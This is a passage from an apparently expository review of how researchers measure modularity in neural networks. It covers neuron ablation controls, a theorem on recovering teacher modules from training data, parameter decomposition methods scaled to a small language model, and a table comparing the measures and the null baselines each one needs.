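The neurons' effects roughly added up, so this result does not show that the model had two copies of a module. A simpler explanation is that any subset with a large enough total effect will do. If each of 12 neurons lowered the model's preference for "Paris" by 1 and the preference started at 2.5, any of the 220 possible sets of three would be enough to reverse it. Non-overlapping subsets were also more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the results. The group of 12 neurons clearly affects the answer, but its boundary depends on how many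 neurons the researcher selected.

### When data determine the modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when training data alone are enough to recover the modules of one type of network. In their setting, a "teacher" network generates the data. It has M modules, each of which is a table of weights, Θ, and each task mixes a few of them:

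W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

The teacher then computes its output as aᵀψ(Wx), where x is the input, ψ is a non-linear function and a is a set of output weights that all tasks share. A "student" network of the same design receives the inputs and outputs for each task, but not the mixture z, so it has to learn its own modules and work out a mixture for each task.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly can also fit every other mixture of the modules. The proof assumes unlimited examples of each training task and some technical conditions, along with three main ones:

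- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training combinations connect all the modules, either directly or through other modules.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The need for connections is the least obvious of these. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has encountered every module but may still fail when a task combines 1 with 6. The order of hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so the student may have learned modules 1 to 3 with one order of units and modules 4 to 6 with another. Adding modules from the two sets would then combine weights that belong to different units. Training tasks that combine 3 with 4 force all six modules to use the same order.

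Fifteen random tasks, three for each of the five pairs, are then almost certain to be enough. For 20 modules connected in the same way, 57 tasks would be enough, even though 20 modules have about a million possible subsets.

The theorem guarantees less about the modules themselves. They match the teacher's only "up to linear transformation", apart from the order and signs of the hidden units. For example, if the teacher has modules A and B, the student might learn

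P = A + B and Q = A − B

The student can still solve every task, including all new combinations, because it can produce A as (P + Q)/2 and B as (P − Q)/2. But its modules are not specialised, since a task that uses only A needs both P and Q. This is the same coordinate problem as before, now in the weights instead of the activity.

A preference for using few modules could resolve the ambiguity, because a task that needs only A takes one module from the pair A and B but two from P and Q. Schug and colleagues mention related work by Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) in which such a penalty identifies the individual parts, although those parts are features that combine linearly. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a different theoretical model and gives conditions for recovering reasoning skills and the routing between them up to relabelling, which means that the modules'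 names are arbitrary but the modules are not mixed together.

Schug and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with their theory. Students recovered the teacher's modules well when the training tasks connected those modules, and noticeably less well otherwise. A little extra capacity helped training succeed. But when each module was either on or off in a task, recovery got worse once students had more than twice the teacher's number of modules or more than eight times its number of hidden units. Students also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had.

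These conditions are hard to apply to a language model. Nobody knows how many modules its training data would require, or which combinations of those modules the data connect. The theorem also describes only students that fit perfectly, and does not show that gradient descent will produce one.

### Dividing the weights without naming subtasks

Parameter decomposition uses the same preference for few active parts to search for modules in a trained network. It describes the network's weights as a sum of components. Unlike a weight mask, which keeps or drops each weight whole, it can split a weight of 5 into 3 from one component and 2 from another. Two functions can therefore use the same weight and still belong to different components.

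Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains the components to meet three goals:

- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- *Simplicity*: each component involves as few layers and independent directions as possible.

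At each training step, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for the current inputs. It adds up only the top few and trains them to match the original output. The researcher has to choose how many to use.

The first tests used toy networks whose correct decomposition was known. One network passes five input features through two hidden units and reconstructs them. Only a few features are present at a time, so each feature's weights should form a separate component, giving five in total. A method that groups whole units could not find five components because there are only two hidden units. Parameter decomposition found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but their magnitudes were about 11% too small.

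In another toy network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions. Braun and colleagues found a component for each function, though some components also helped compute a second function.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. They divide each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which is the product of one column and one row of numbers. Small networks estimate each piece's importance g for a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

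m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. Training keeps the output close to the original while penalising high values of g. On the network with five features and a larger one with 40, the pieces had the right directions to three decimal places and were within about 1% of the right size.

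The two methods gave different results for the toy network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. The attribution-based method divided the output weights into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method produced 50 pieces that were active together, which amounts to one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey were originally unsure which answer was correct, even though they had designed this small network themselves. They now favour the single component, and blame the earlier result on a poor choice of how many components to add up. The stochastic method also produced about one piece per function when the penalty on importance was too high, but it then reproduced the network's output poorly.

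### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Kimi K3, the largest downloadable model mentioned earlier, has about 40,000 times as many.

They also made the test stricter by searching for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, in addition to removing such pieces at random. For example, suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, so both look unimportant, but removing only one changes the output. The stricter test also rules out a decomposition with a separate component for every training example, which could reproduce all the outputs without revealing any general computation.

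Bushnaq and colleagues think that subnetworks found with learned masks are unlikely to pass this kind of test. Mask training tests the network only with the weights the mask keeps, not with some of the other weights partly restored.

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 for each token. Many had recognisable roles. For example, two pieces together made the model attend to recent tokens. Their weights spanned several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of this mechanism.

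With parameter decomposition, the number of pieces in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. With transcoders, an alternative method that trains simpler functions to imitate a network's layers, the number of parts in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Parameter decomposition therefore seems to depend less on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the network.

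Other results are less encouraging:

- With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.
- A short search for damaging combinations of "unimportant" pieces did moderate harm, but a search 16 times as long ruined the output.
- Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs.
- Decompositions with different random starting points agreed only weakly. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before the decomposition was trained.

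Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give the last result. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, runs could disagree without any of them being wrong, which would be a reason not to treat a single piece as "the" module for a function.

With parameter decomposition, researchers don't need to name subtasks, but they still choose the data, the type of piece and the relative importance of the training goals. They also have to recognise that two inputs need the same operation before concluding that the network reuses a piece for it. Composition is even harder to establish, because their diagrams of how pieces influence one another do not yet explain the full computation.

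### What each measure needs

The table compares the main measures by what the researcher must supply, which of the four properties each tests, and which baseline a result must beat.

| Measure | What the researcher supplies | Property tested | Null comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing scores | The rule or class for each input | Specialisation | Random routing |
| Q and n-cut | A measure of connection strength and often the number of groups | None directly | The same network with shuffled weights |
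| Importance and coherence of clusters | A way to cluster units | Specialisation, weakly | Random groups of the same size from the same layer |
| Weight masks | Examples of each subtask and a penalty on mask size | Specialisation and self-containment; reuse if an operation occurs twice | Masks on untrained networks; removal of equally many random weights |
| Double dissociation index | Two functions and a type of map | Specialisation; self-containment in part | Random maps; tasks that should share a computation |
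| Recombination | The parts, their interface and the correct result | Self-containment and composability; reuse if a part works in several places | Random or unrelated parts with the same tuning |
| Tree reconstruction error | The parts of each input and a way to combine their codes | None directly | Codes shuffled between inputs |
| Circuit overlap | Two tasks, altered inputs and a circuit size | Reuse, weakly | Overlap between unrelated tasks |
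| Removal of experts | Labelled text and the number of experts to remove | Specialisation; self-containment in part | Removal of random experts that are used equally often |
| Parameter decomposition | Data, a type of piece and the weight of each training goal | Specialisation; reuse once someone identifies the shared operation | Repeated runs; decomposition of an untrained network |

A weak null comparison can make almost any group of neurons look meaningful. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered when a small model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting their activity to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity from other questions about capitals had almost no effect either. The neurons were supplying a nearly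 constant signal that the model relied on, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. The random control, though otherwise fair, could not reveal this.

### One standard or several

Results would be easier to compare if researchers agreed on a standard measure. At present, two studies may disagree because they examined different networks or only because they used different measures. Li and Subramani found that a circuit depended more on the choice of method than on the choice of task. A standard fixed in advance would also leave researchers less room to choose a threshold or a type of unit after seeing the results, as pre-registration does for a single study.

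A single score would have to combine properties that can vary independently. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues describe a modular system as one in which strongly connected components correspond to functions, and each module has a unique purpose for which the system consistently reuses it. This definition includes wiring, specialisation and reuse. A network with two separate multipliers would score well on wiring and specialisation but badly on reuse, and an average would hide the difference. Their survey also cites evidence that a model's performance on simple tasks is often unrelated to its performance on tasks that combine the same skills, so a good result for one property may be weak evidence about another.

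Researchers could also start optimizing networks for a standard score. Golechha and colleagues trained networks to score well on clusterability, but the clusters did not gain separate functions.

The alternative is to match the measure to its purpose. Sun and Guyon cite von Luxburg and colleagues, who argue that no clustering method is best for every field and that people should judge a clustering by its intended use. Researchers would test self-containment if they wanted to delete a dangerous ability, and composability if they wanted to move a part to another model. But they could choose whichever purpose suits their results, unless they state it beforehand.

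The case for several measures seems stronger, but researchers could still standardise the networks on which they test them. This has already helped in parameter decomposition, where the disagreement over the output weights came to light because the stochastic method's developers reused the toy networks from the earlier work. A wider collection could include networks with one shared multiplier, networks with two copies, and networks whose wiring looks modular but whose functions are not separate. It should also include networks with several correct decompositions, to show which methods confidently produce only one.
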